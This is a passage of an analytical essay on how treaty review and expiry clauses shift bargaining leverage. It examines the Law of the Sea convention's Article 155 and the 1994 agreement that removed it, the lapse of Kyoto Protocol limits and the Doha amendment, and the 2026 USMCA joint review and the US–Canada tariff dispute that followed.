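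The ban treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. Unlike the NPT conference in May, it produced an agreed declaration, which rejected nuclear deterrence and called on all other states to join the treaty, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Agreement was easier because no state with nuclear weapons was a party. The parties also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, as Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reported. The treaty does not require the governments that carried out most of the tests to contribute.

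## The review conference removed from the law of the sea

The ban treaty's parties can set any rules they like for one another, but those rules don't bind any state with nuclear weapons. Developing countries had faced a similar problem with the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. Under the 1982 text, they would have had a review conference far more powerful than any under the NPT, but most of the industrial states it was aimed at stayed out of the convention until a second agreement, in 1994, removed the conference.

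### The dispute over the deep seabed

Governments negotiated the convention from 1973 to 1982, and it covers navigation, fishing, pollution and much else. Part XI deals with the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction, which it calls "the Area". Parts of that floor hold polymetallic nodules, which are lumps of rock containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Only a few industrial countries had companies that might be able to collect them. Multinational Monitor (1982) listed six consortia exploring the deep sea. One combined the American firm Kennecott with British, Canadian and Japanese partners, and another joined US Steel with Belgian and Italian companies.

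Developing countries wanted the minerals to be the "common heritage of mankind", with an international body controlling the mining and sharing the proceeds. Some also mined the same metals on land and feared seabed production would lower prices. The industrial states wanted secure access for their companies.

The compromise was a "parallel system" in which states and companies could mine under contract with a new International Seabed Authority, while the Authority's own mining company, the Enterprise, would work areas reserved for it. The parties would finance the Enterprise's first mine through interest-free loans and loan guarantees. The American share could be as high as 25 per cent, according to *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea* (Oxman, 1981). Contractors would have to sell the Enterprise their technology if it could not buy equivalent equipment on the open market.

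Developing countries accepted private mining before anyone knew whether the Enterprise would work, and Article 155 gave them a chance to change the system later.

### How Article 155 would have worked

The official text, published by the United Nations, sets out the procedure in four steps:

1. Fifteen years after commercial production began under a plan approved by the Authority, the parties would hold a review conference. It would ask, among other things, whether mining had benefited mankind as a whole, whether a few states had monopolised it, and whether developing countries had received a fair share.
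2. The conference would try to agree on any changes by consensus.
3. If it had not agreed after five years, three quarters of all the parties could adopt amendments to the mining system within the following 12 months.
4. Once three quarters of the parties had ratified the amendments, a further 12 months would pass and the amendments would then bind every party, including those that had voted against them.

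An NPT review conference, by contrast, can do no more than agree on a document, which any party can block. The general review that the law of the sea provides for every five years, under Article 154, is similarly weak. It can lead to improvements only through the Authority's ordinary procedures, which require consensus in the Council, the Authority's 36-member executive body, for any amendment to Part XI. Article 155 was the only way to change the mining system over the objections of the states that did the mining.

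The conference had to preserve the common heritage principle and could not alter rights under existing contracts. No imposed amendment could have taken effect until at least 21 years after mining began. A state could also leave the whole convention on one year's notice, without giving reasons. Amendments would take effect a year after the last necessary ratification, so a state that gave notice promptly could leave at about the time an amendment took effect. Oxman, who followed the negotiations closely, assumed that the United States would leave if a new mining system took effect without US ratification.

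The leverage in Article 155 therefore depended on how much a mining state would lose by leaving. Suppose such a state values the convention at 100 under the existing rules, at 40 after an amendment it dislikes, and being outside it at 70. It would leave rather than accept the amendment, so the most the others could make it lose is 30. The convention allowed no reservations to Part XI, so a state leaving over mining would also give up its treaty rights on navigation and everything else. But the United States regarded most of those rules as customary law, binding even without the treaty, and in 1983 it announced it would follow them without joining. If that raised the value of being outside to 90, the others could make the state lose only 10.

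### Why the industrial states stayed out

The United States and West Germany passed their own seabed mining laws in 1980, two years before the convention was finished, so their companies could hope for a licence at home if the negotiations went badly.

Ronald Reagan ordered a review of the draft soon after taking office. In a statement on 29 January 1982, he said the United States would return to the talks with six objectives (Reagan Library 1982). One was that no amendment should take effect without the approval of the participating states, which for the United States meant the Senate's approval.

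The summary record of the United Nations' *168th Plenary meeting* (1982), held in April, shows how far apart the two sides were. The draft then let two thirds of the parties impose amendments on the rest. Leigh Ratiner, the American delegate, asked why they should be able to change a system that governments had spent years negotiating by consensus. He proposed that amendments take effect only after every party had ratified them, which would have given each party a veto.

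Jens Evensen of Norway, speaking for a group of 11 developed countries, sought a middle course. He acknowledged that Article 155 was "an integral part of the compromise" on the parallel system, but called it a serious obstacle to universal acceptance of the convention. His group wanted to keep the conference but exempt each state from amendments it had not ratified. The final text raised the threshold for amendments to three quarters, but they would still bind states that had not ratified them.

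The conference adopted the convention on 30 April by 130 votes to four, with 17 abstentions. If all 151 states had joined, the 21 that had voted against or abstained would have been too few to block a three-quarters majority. Yet, as Reagan pointed out on 9 July, they accounted for more than 60 per cent of both the world's output and contributions to the United Nations (Reagan Library, 1982). He announced that the United States would not sign. His objections included amendments that could bind the country without its approval, compulsory technology transfer, too little American influence over decisions, and no assured access for future miners.

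Article 155 was thus one objection among several, and perhaps not the decisive one for Reagan. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty* quotes his diary for 29 June, which records a decision not to sign "even without seabed mining provisions". If he meant it, no concession on the review would have won him over. But Evensen's group was trying to save the convention, and its members also thought the article would keep states out. Britain and West Germany refused to sign. France and Japan signed but did not ratify until governments had changed Part XI.

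### The 1994 agreement

In July 1990 the United Nations secretary-general began informal consultations on Part XI, according to InforMEA's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*. They ended with a new agreement on 28 July 1994, less than four months before the convention was due to take effect with hardly any industrial members. The United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) prevails over the 1982 text wherever the two conflict, and any state that has joined the convention since then has accepted both. The main changes were these:

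| Subject | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the mining system | A conference that could impose amendments on all parties | A review at any time, if the Council recommends one |
| Votes needed to block a major Council decision | 10 of 36 on questions requiring three quarters | Three, if they come from the same four-member group |
| The Enterprise's first mine | Parties must help to finance it | No duty to finance it |
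| Mining technology | Contractors must sell it to the Enterprise in some circumstances | The Enterprise and developing states buy it on commercial terms |
| Production | A ceiling tied to demand for nickel | No ceiling |

The agreement set aside the paragraphs of Article 155 that called for the conference and let it impose amendments. It kept the paragraphs that limited what a review could change, which protected the basic principles and existing contracts.

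Three quarters of the parties can still bind the rest to an amendment of Part XI, but the Council must first approve it without a formal objection. The agreement reserves a Council seat for the state that had the largest economy when the convention took effect, which was the United States. If the United States joined, it could block any amendment by formally objecting in the Council. Ken Adelman, who had lobbied allied governments against the convention on Reagan's behalf, later supported joining. UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. Accession to the Law of the Sea Convention* quotes him as saying that the changes had removed "virtually all the barnacles we denounced".

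The 1994 agreement also added deadlines that help the miners. A state whose company plans to apply for a mining contract can require the Council to finish the necessary rules within two years. If the Council misses that deadline while an application is pending, it must still consider the application and provisionally approve it under whatever rules and principles exist. When the Authority's technical commission recommends a project, the Council normally has 60 days to decide, and the project counts as approved if it does not. Prolonged disagreement therefore helps mining go ahead, whereas under Article 155 it would eventually have let the majority change the system.

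Developing countries got something in return. The industrial states that joined accepted that the seabed was the common heritage of mankind, and agreed to work through the Authority and contribute to its budget. The Enterprise kept its reserved areas. Developing countries received a voting group in the Council that can block decisions, as the industrial states can. They also got an assistance fund for countries whose land-based mines suffer from seabed production, but its money can come only from contractors' payments and voluntary contributions, so it will have little until mining begins.

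### Why the developing countries gave up the review

They had enough votes to keep Article 155 but needed the industrial states more than those states needed them. Without the industrial members, the Enterprise would have had little money or technology, and the Authority few companies to regulate. The industrial states could keep their national mining laws, and they were in no hurry, since Reagan had said that the market did not yet justify commercial production. The industrial states were in the same position as Germany and Italy before the NPT, which had leverage because they had not yet signed. A mining state that had joined and come to rely on the convention would have found it harder to leave, but most mining states never reached that point while Article 155 was in force.

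The developing countries may also have given up little that they still valued. By 1994 the expected mining boom had not happened, and the new agreement refers to the "prolonged delay" in commercial production and to the spread of "market-oriented approaches". A right to reopen the rules 15 years after the start of an industry that might never exist was worth much less than it had seemed in the 1970s. This helps explain why the developing countries agreed with little resistance, but not why the bargain almost entirely favoured the industrial states. Poor mining prospects also reduced what the industrial states stood to lose from the review, yet they still insisted on removing it.

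### American licences outside the convention

The United States signed the 1994 agreement the day after its adoption, but the Senate has never approved the convention. In April 2025 Donald Trump ordered his administration to speed up seabed mining permits under the 1980 American law, including permits for international waters. *A Vancouver Company's Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed* (James, 2026) criticised this as a way for companies to bypass the international protections.

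The leading applicant is The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that has applied through an American subsidiary. By September 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the agency in charge, had certified the subsidiary's application to explore. It was the first such certification since Trump returned to office, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The center and a Hawaiian conservation group sued, arguing that the agency had illegally withheld the application materials from public review. In November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December on both an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

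Other companies are following. Deep Sea Minerals Corp. announced in June that its application to explore the Pacific seabed had passed an early compliance check (Schuler, 2026, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*). The exploration leases that the administration awarded in November, by contrast, cover American federal waters (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*), so they lie outside the Authority's control.

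China's foreign ministry said in April 2025 that Trump's order violated international law. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, also objected, and in July 2025 the Council asked its legal and technical commission to investigate whether any of the Authority's contractors were breaching their obligations. The Authority can pressure companies that hold its contracts, and the convention bars its parties from recognising mineral rights acquired outside it. If smelters and manufacturers in those countries refused the metals, a mine with an American licence would be less profitable. But the parties have no procedure for changing the United States' obligations, because it never joined the convention.

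Article 155 would not have helped against mining under an American licence, even if it had still applied. The 15 years before the review conference would have started only when production began under a plan approved by the Authority, and American-licensed mining would not have counted. If approved production had begun in 2027, the conference would have met in 2042 and could not have imposed an amendment before 2048.

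### Was near-universal membership worth it?

The convention had 172 parties by August 2026, according to United Nations figures. They include China, Russia, Japan and nearly all of Europe, so most countries able to mine the deep seabed have accepted that they need the Authority's permission. If developing countries had kept Article 155, they might have had a powerful review conference with few mining states in it. Other industrial states might then have issued licences of their own, and the United States would have looked much less isolated.

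This is a good defence of the 1994 bargain. Developing countries gave up a distant power over states that would probably have stayed out, and in return got weaker obligations that applied immediately to the states that joined. The United States still did not join, although its objections had shaped many of the changes. Developing countries could have made the removal of Article 155 conditional on American ratification, but that would have let the Senate hold up everyone else's membership. Instead, they gave up the review for all parties at once, which left the United States with both the improved terms and the option of staying out.

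## The expiry of rich countries' duties under the Kyoto Protocol

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate agreement, industrial countries accepted binding limits on their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012, while developing countries accepted none. Unless the industrial countries agreed to new limits, they would have none from 1 January 2013. They could therefore escape their main duty more easily than in the law of the sea, where most industrial states stayed out until developing countries gave up a review that could have changed the mining rules.

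### How the limits worked

The protocol supplements the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992. The Centre for International Law's *1997 Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) sets each industrial country's limit as a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. The limit was 92 per cent for the European Community, 94 for Japan and Canada, 100 for Russia and 108 for Australia. Canada could therefore emit an average of 94 per cent of its 1990 total each year, or 4.7 times that total over the five years. The United States had a limit of 93 per cent but never ratified the protocol.

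A country that emitted more than its limit could buy unused allowances from another. It could also pay for projects that cut emissions in developing countries and receive credits that counted towards its own target. Developing countries earned money from these credits, and a 2 per cent levy on the credits helped the most vulnerable of these countries adapt to climate change. The limits created the demand for credits, so developing countries had a financial as well as an environmental reason to want the limits renewed.

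The protocol had no end date, but its first limits did, and the parties had to start discussing the next ones at least seven years before then. Three quarters of those voting could adopt an amendment, but no country could receive a new limit without its written consent. An amendment took effect only after three quarters of all the parties had accepted it, and it bound only those that had accepted it. Any country that had been a party for three years could leave on one year's notice, without giving a reason.

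Kyoto's rules gave the weaker parties much less power than the NPT did in 1995, when a majority could extend every party's obligations. Developing countries were a majority under Kyoto too, but they could not renew any of the rich countries' emissions limits by vote.

### Four countries refuse

Talks on new limits began in 2005, according to C2ES's *COP17 Summary* (2011). In December 2010, two years before the existing limits expired, Russia and Japan each told the climate secretariat that they would not accept new ones. The UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2013) records both refusals, dated two days apart. Dawn's *Canada withdraws from Kyoto Protocol* (2011) reported that Canada had taken the same position. New Zealand later chose a target outside the protocol.

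The refusing countries reasonably objected that the two largest emitters, the United States and China, had no limits. Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, argued that the protocol therefore "cannot work", according to DW's *Quitting Kyoto* (2011). But Maclean's pointed out that neither Canada's Conservative government nor its Liberal predecessors had met the country's own target.

Kent announced on 12 December 2011 that Canada would leave the protocol altogether, the first country to do so. China Daily (2011) reported that the government had to give notice by the end of the year or face the penalty for missing its target. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the limits expired.

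Kent said that leaving would save about $14 billion in penalties. The protocol imposed no fines, so the figure was probably the cost of buying enough foreign credits to cover the shortfall. Under the compliance rules, a country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess, plus 30 per cent, out of its allowance for the next period. A country that refused a new limit would have no such allowance, so the penalty could take effect only if the offender accepted a second limit.

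Japan, Russia and New Zealand did not need to withdraw from the Protocol because their limits expired. They remained parties and kept their seats at the meetings. New Zealand even ratified the amendment that set new limits, since it placed none on New Zealand.

### The price of a second period

Governments met in Durban, South Africa, from 28 November to 11 December 2011. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 November* (2011) reports that the main developing-country groups all wanted a second period of emission limits. The African Group warned that carbon markets would collapse without one and said African soil should not become the protocol's "graveyard". The small island states wanted the period to last no more than five years.

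Developing countries had little to bargain with because they had no emission limits of their own that they could offer to keep observing or threaten to abandon. They could withhold consent from other parts of the package, and Venezuela said it would reject a text approving market mechanisms unless there was a second commitment period. But many developing countries sold credits through such markets and also wanted the Green Climate Fund, a new body for financing climate projects that was part of the same package. Venezuela's delegate complained of threats implying that if her country blocked one of the texts, there would be neither a second period nor a fund. If she was right, other governments were using developing countries' need for a second period as leverage against them.

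The European Union was by far the largest emitter among the industrial parties still willing to accept new limits. It would accept them only if all countries agreed to negotiate a new, legally binding framework that covered everyone.

The EU's plan divided the developing countries. The small island states and the least developed countries joined the EU in a public statement supporting it. Growing emissions from China and India threatened them as much as emissions from Europe did, so they had good reason to want a new treaty. China and India had more to lose, since Kyoto had not limited their emissions. The EU had to assure them that they would only need to turn their existing pledges into legal arrangements, and that the new treaty would not apply until 2020.

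India held out over the treaty's legal form until early Sunday morning, when the conference was more than a day over schedule. The conference president then asked delegates to settle the matter in a huddle on the floor. They replaced "legal outcome" with "agreed outcome with legal force", a phrase both India and the EU could accept. The parties committed to finishing the new agreement by 2015 and agreed to start a second Kyoto period in January 2013. Connie Hedegaard, the European climate commissioner, said that the "EU's strategy worked", according to Scoop's *Durban Conference Delivers Breakthrough For Climate*.

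### What the new limits covered

The parties adopted the new limits a year later in Doha, Qatar. The table gives the main ones as percentages of base-year emissions.

| Party | 2008–2012 | 2013–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 92 | 80 |
| Australia | 108 | 99.5 |
| Norway | 101 | 84 |
| Switzerland | 92 | 84.2 |
| Ukraine | 100 | 76 |
| Belarus | None in force | 88 |
| Kazakhstan | None | 95 |
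| Japan | 94 | None |
| Russia | 100 | None |
| New Zealand | 100 | None |
| Canada | 94 | Withdrew |

The Doha amendment set limits for 37 countries, 28 of them EU members or, in Croatia's case, about to join. The others included Iceland, Liechtenstein and Monaco. *UN conference adopts extension of Kyoto accord* (Ritter, 2012) put the 37 countries' share of global emissions at about 15 per cent. The Irish government's figure, published by the Oireachtas (2012), the Irish parliament, was about 13 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions in 2011, but the government's list of participants left out Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

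The lower figure may be closer to what the amendment achieved. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had not accepted it when it took effect, according to the United Nations' *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* (2012). One likely reason is a rule that cancelled any allowance above a country's average emissions from 2008 to 2010. Emissions in the former Soviet republics had fallen steeply when their economies collapsed in the 1990s, so a limit based on 1990 emissions could leave them with a large surplus to sell. Ukraine objected in a note to the amendment that its surplus was "legitimately acquired sovereign property". The rule made the limits more meaningful but gave these countries less reason to accept them.

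The participants aimed to bring their emissions at least 18 per cent below 1990 levels, compared with 5 per cent in the first period. This comparison overstates the gain, because the countries least willing to make cuts had dropped out. When the EU accepted the amendment, it declared that the laws needed for its 20 per cent cut were already in force. It had offered to cut by 30 per cent if other developed countries made comparable efforts, but it kept to 20. Developing countries had therefore agreed to negotiate a treaty covering themselves in return for an international promise of cuts that Europe was probably going to make anyway.

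The island states and several others also lost the argument over the length of the period. They wanted five years because the targets were weak and a short period would have brought the next negotiation sooner, but the EU got eight. As a partial concession, each country with an emissions limit had to revisit it by 2014. Only the country itself could propose tightening its limit, but a simplified procedure meant that its proposal passed unless more than three quarters of those voting objected.

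The parties also used access to the carbon market as an incentive. From 2013, only countries with new limits could trade allowances and credits for the second period. This did not persuade Japan, Russia or New Zealand to accept new limits, probably because a country without a limit has little need to buy credits. Excluding them also left fewer possible buyers for developing countries' credits.

Ratification took almost eight years. The amendment needed 144 acceptances, and Nigeria submitted the last on 2 October 2020, hours before the deadline for it to take effect that year, according to Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020). It entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it governed. Some developing countries also contributed to the delay. Egypt and Bolivia, which had both criticised the Durban texts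 as too weak, waited until 2020 to accept the amendment, whereas the EU had accepted it in December 2017. In the meantime, governments could apply the limits provisionally or through their own laws, so the delay affected the limits' legal standing more than it affected emissions.

### What the deadline did achieve

Kyoto's expiry date gave leverage to the industrial countries, because a lapse would end their duties and deprive developing countries of both emission cuts and income. If enough non-nuclear states had let the NPT lapse, they would at least have regained the freedom to build nuclear weapons, but developing countries had no comparable duty to escape under Kyoto. They had to offer something new to keep the benefits they already had, and only the EU and a few others were willing to make that trade.

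The deadline still forced governments to negotiate. Talks on new emission limits had to start seven years before the first period ended, which put them on the agenda in 2005. The approaching gap between periods then made the Durban conference more urgent than a routine review would have been. The conference produced a second period, a date for a universal treaty and an operating framework for the Green Climate Fund. Developing countries found it harder to obtain money. In Doha, they asked for a timetable for reaching the $100 billion a year that rich countries had promised by 2020, but Ritter reports that they got only a general pledge to "identify pathways" for raising more.

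It is also doubtful that permanent limits would have worked better. Some governments might have rejected them in 1997 or insisted on looser ones. Canada left before its limit expired, and the United States never had one in force. However, if the old limits had continued until the parties agreed on new ones, Japan, Russia and New Zealand would have had to stay within them or withdraw openly. Some might have withdrawn, but they would have had to take responsibility for doing so. China criticised Canada heavily for leaving, whereas letting a limit expire attracts less attention.

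### The Paris Agreement

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, on the schedule set in Durban. It has no end date and applies to rich and poor countries alike. Each party must submit a new climate plan every five years, but it chooses its own target and has no legal duty to reach it. Developing countries thus gave up their exemption, and rich countries replaced negotiated limits with targets they set themselves. Kyoto's second commitment period ended in 2020, and governments did not agree a third.

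A global stocktake every five years assesses the parties' collective progress without judging individual countries. The first ended in Dubai in December 2023 with a call for "transitioning away from fossil fuels", which no earlier climate conference had adopted. Governments were supposed to use the results in their next plans, due in February 2025, but only 13 of the 195 parties met that deadline. At the Belém conference in November 2025, more than 80 countries supported a roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels, but the main decision did not mention fossil fuels at all. As at the NPT reviews, a government that dislikes an earlier commitment can keep it out of the next text. The stocktake has changed what governments are willing to say together, but there is little evidence so far that it has changed their emissions.

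The Paris Agreement is as easy to leave as Kyoto. After the first three years, a party can withdraw with one year's notice and without giving reasons. The United States left on 4 November 2020 under Donald Trump, rejoined in February 2021 under Joe Biden, and left again in January 2026 after Trump returned to office. No other country left after the first American exit, so the agreement survived the departure of one powerful state. But the remaining parties could not penalise the United States for leaving, and the poorer ones lost money. Trump stopped $2 billion in promised American payments to the Green Climate Fund in 2017 and cancelled a further $4 billion in pledges in 2025.

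## The 2026 review of the North American trade agreement

An expiry date allowed rich countries to shed their duties under the Kyoto Protocol, and the United States asked for one in its trade agreement with Mexico and Canada. That agreement, the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), replaced the 1994 North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) on 1 July 2020. It lets most goods cross the three countries' borders duty-free if they meet its rules of origin, which set how much of a product must come from the region.

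### How the review clause works

Under Article 34.7, published in the International Trade Administration's *Final Provisions* (2023), the agreement ends after 16 years, on 1 July 2036, unless all three countries renew it. On the sixth anniversary, their trade ministers hold a joint review, and each head of government states in writing whether to extend it. If all three agree, the agreement begins a new 16-year term, and the countries hold the next review within six years. An extension in 2026 would have carried the agreement to 2042, according to CBS News' *U.S. says it won't extend key trade deal with Canada and Mexico* (2026).

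If any country declines to extend the agreement, the ministers must meet to review it every year until it expires. The three leaders can still extend it at any time before then by confirming in writing that they want to.

This is a strict form of the "green light" extension that some non-nuclear states wanted for the NPT. Any one of the three governments can block renewal of the USMCA, whereas a majority could have renewed the NPT. But a refusal in the sixth year does not change any party's rights for another ten years. A government that wants to leave sooner can withdraw under Article 34.6 on six months' notice, without giving a reason. The agreement would then continue between the other two.

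### Why Canada and Mexico accepted it

The first Trump administration originally wanted the agreement to expire after five years unless the president decided to continue it. An American trade official argued that it takes "a fair amount of political pressure" to get countries to update such agreements. Canada, Mexico and much of American business objected that companies would be reluctant to invest under rules that might soon disappear. The governments compromised on a longer term with an early review.

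Canada and Mexico had poor alternatives to a deal. As the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026) recounts, Donald Trump repeatedly threatened to leave NAFTA, which would have ended duty-free trade, and in 2018 he put tariffs on their steel and aluminium. His negotiators reached a preliminary deal with Mexico first, so Canada had reason to fear being left out. Robert Lighthizer, then the American trade representative, later called the metal tariffs "critical to changing the dynamics" of the talks.

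Lighthizer openly stated the purpose of the review in 2019, when he told Congress that because of it the United States would never again have "permanently given away its economic leverage". Six months before the first review, the current trade representative quoted the remark approvingly in *Opening Statement for House Ways and Means and Senate Finance Committees* (Greer, 2025). This reasoning is close to Meyer's argument that a state expecting to bargain from strength later will want flexible terms now.

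### What the United States wanted from the review

Jamieson Greer told Congress that a "rubberstamp" of the agreement was not in the national interest, and that he would recommend renewal only if Canada and Mexico resolved a list of American complaints. He also described what they had already done.

| | Mexico | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Main American demands | Use less content from outside the region; enforce labour law better; change energy policies; address the effect of seasonal produce on American growers | Open the dairy market; address the effect of streaming and online news laws on American companies; end provincial bans on American alcohol; change provincial purchasing rules |
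| Steps taken by December 2025 | Proposed higher tariffs on over 1,400 products from China and other countries without a trade agreement; strengthened intellectual property rules; brought export controls closer to American ones | Gave way on a digital services tax; removed retaliatory tariffs on over $20 billion of American exports |

He wanted both countries to tighten the rules of origin for industrial goods and bring their tariffs, export controls and investment screening closer to American policy. They would also have to accept penalties for companies that moved production out of the United States to take advantage of weaker regulation.

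The approaching review probably helped produce some of these concessions. Greer said the talks with Mexico were meant to settle specific problems beforehand so that both sides could enter the review in a good position. But Trump had imposed tariffs on Canada and Mexico in February 2025, ostensibly over fentanyl and border security, which gave them plenty of reason to placate him even without a review date. It is hard to say how much the review clause contributed.

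### The decision of 1 July and the talks with Mexico

The ministers met by video on 1 July 2026. Canada and Mexico confirmed that they wanted to extend the agreement for another 16 years. The United States "did not agree to renew the USMCA in its current form", according to USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026). The statement added that the agreement was "not renewed", but the law firm White & Case, in *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026), advised companies that all existing rights and tariff preferences remained in place and that the extension was "deferred, not lost". The Congressional Research Service noted that by late September the three governments had not announced a date or format for the yearly reviews.

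The United States has preferred to negotiate with its partners one at a time. It held rounds of talks with Mexico in May, June and July on rules of origin, cars, steel, aluminium, agriculture and labour. Canada had not started detailed negotiations on a text by the July meeting. This gave Mexico a chance to settle first, as it did in 2018, and made it harder for the two weaker parties to hold out together. Both still say they want the three-country agreement renewed.

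### Canada walks away

On 20 July Trump announced 50 per cent tariffs on a wide range of Canadian goods. He used a 1930 law that no president had used for tariffs before, according to CSIS's *Understanding President Trump’s New Tariffs on Canadian Imports*. The White House said it was responding to discrimination against American alcohol, cars and dairy products. Alcohol and dairy were also on Greer's list for the review, so the tariffs and the review served some of the same purposes.

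The two governments had about a month to negotiate before the tariffs began. *Five Things* (Baxter, 2026) reports that the talks collapsed close to a deal and that the duties took effect on 22 August on about C$28 billion of goods. Prime Minister Mark Carney had told his team to leave the talks. He said the United States had tried to limit Canada's right to sign trade deals with other countries, keep some car tariffs and restrict protections for Canada's languages (Parks, 2026, *Carney outlines last-minute issues with US-Canada trade negotiations*). Greer disputed parts of this account, including the claim that French-language rules had been a major obstacle.

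Canada retaliated on 8 September with tariffs on C$27.6 billion of American goods. Three weeks later the United States banned imports of Canadian alcoholic drinks, motorcycles and some dairy products. Trump also threatened to double the tariff on Canadian cars to 50 per cent on 1 January 2027, but by early December he had not signed an order to do so.

Since the review, the United States has obtained very little from Canada. Canada has moved away from American policy on China, which Greer wanted it to follow more closely. In November it extended exemptions for some Chinese steel and aluminium until the end of 2028, in return for lower Chinese tariffs on frozen pork, seafood and other products. Greer said this "gives me pause".

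### The November summit and after

Carney and the Mexican president, Claudia Sheinbaum, met on 17 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, China, and repeated that they wanted to renew the agreement. Trump met each of them separately the next day. Sheinbaum said that Mexico's talks were "very far along". Carney, who had just under 20 minutes with Trump, described his talks as "two steps forward, one step back" (Percival, 2026, *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*).

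Both sides in the Canadian dispute have since softened a little. Greer said on 25 November that a deal would need to include "something that accommodates Canada". Percival's *Trump administration signals opening for Canada trade deal* (2026) reports that Canada's trade minister, Dominic LeBlanc, had accepted that an interim deal would probably keep some American tariffs on cars, steel, aluminium and lumber. LeBlanc also said Canada would rather keep negotiating into January or February than sign a bad agreement.

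Canadian officials now hope for a preliminary deal at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. EconoTimes' *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20* (2026) reports Greer as saying that all three countries could reach an interim agreement there, with technical work to follow. Percival's *Canada eyes trade deal with Trump within two weeks* (2026) reports that Steve Verheul, who negotiated the USMCA for Canada, fears that accepting a permanent minimum tariff now would make it much harder for Canada to return to tariff-free trade when the wider agreement is negotiated.

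### Who would lose more from a lapse

The leverage test is how each side would fare if the agreement ended. The trade figures below come from Blanco's *What ‘Not Renewed’ Means*. The last two rows compare them with each economy's size in 2025, which was roughly $30 trillion for the United States, $2.3 trillion for Canada and $1.9 trillion for Mexico.

| | With Mexico | With Canada |
|---|---|---|
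| American goods trade, 2025 | $872 billion | $716 billion |
| Share of American goods exports | About 15% | About 15% |
| American share of the partner's goods imports | 38% | 59% |
| Trade as a share of the American economy | About 3% | About 2% |
| Trade as a share of the partner's economy | Almost half | Almost a third |

The United States has a great deal at stake, since Mexico and Canada are its two largest export markets, but it has far less at stake relative to the size of its economy than they do. In 2024 it bought about three quarters of Canada's goods exports and more than four fifths of Mexico's.

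These figures overstate the cost of a lapse, because trade would continue at higher tariffs. They also don't show how much some American industries would suffer. American carmakers build vehicles across all three countries, and Blanco gives the example of a car with an American engine and a Mexican frame that is assembled in Mexico. The Canadian Vehicle Manufacturers' Association, which represents Ford, General Motors and Stellantis, told a parliamentary committee in November that American vehicle exports to Canada had fallen by 25 per cent and Canadian exports to the United States by 17 per cent. Those losses give Canada some bargaining power, but mainly through the companies and voters who complain to Washington.

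The United States can also change how much its partners would lose if the agreement ended. It now charges a 10 per cent tariff on most Canadian goods but exempts those that meet the USMCA's rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Canada Trade Relations*. Raising such a general tariff makes the exemption more valuable to Canada and Mexico, so they have more to lose. Before the 1995 NPT vote, the nuclear exporters could weaken the threat of a lapse in a similar way.

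### Permanent leverage or protection from a sudden exit

Americas Quarterly's *USMCA and the Politics of Permanent Leverage* (2026) argues that the United States wants to keep the review open and has little incentive to reach a final deal. Under the review clause, the United States can decline each year to renew the agreement, keep all its rights under it and return with new demands. Canada and Mexico could also refuse renewal, but they are seeking it.

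Delay may even benefit the United States directly. A company choosing where to build a factory that will run for 20 years cannot count on duty-free access from Canada or Mexico after 2036, and it can avoid that risk by building in the United States. Jean Charest, a former premier of Quebec who advises Carney, said in November that Canadian companies were already considering a move south. He blamed the tariffs, which are a more immediate worry than an expiry date ten years away, but uncertainty about renewal gives companies another reason to move.

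Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* (2026) views the clause more favorably. It describes the 16-year term as a way to make governments revisit the agreement without the disruption a hard expiry date could cause. It argues that the review itself worked as planned, but that the governments overloaded it with disputes about tariffs, migration and fentanyl that belonged elsewhere. That is a reasonable criticism of how they conducted the review, but it is difficult to see what would have stopped the United States from using a renewal it controlled to get other things it wanted.

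The long period before the agreement expires has still protected the weaker parties, Canada and Mexico. Under the original American proposal, the agreement would have expired on 1 July 2025, a few months after Trump put new tariffs on both countries, unless he chose to continue it. Instead, it is due to last more than seven years after his term ends in January 2029, so Canada and Mexico can wait for a president who values it more.

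Canada probably also found it easier to walk away in August because most of its exports were still exempt from American tariffs. Only about 13 per cent of American imports from Canada were charged duty in 2025, most likely because the rest met the agreement's rules, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The August tariffs hurt the industries concerned, but they covered goods worth about 5 per cent of what Canada had sold to the United States that year, and rejecting Trump's terms did not immediately put the exemption at risk. If the whole agreement had been due to expire that week, Carney would have found it much harder to refuse.

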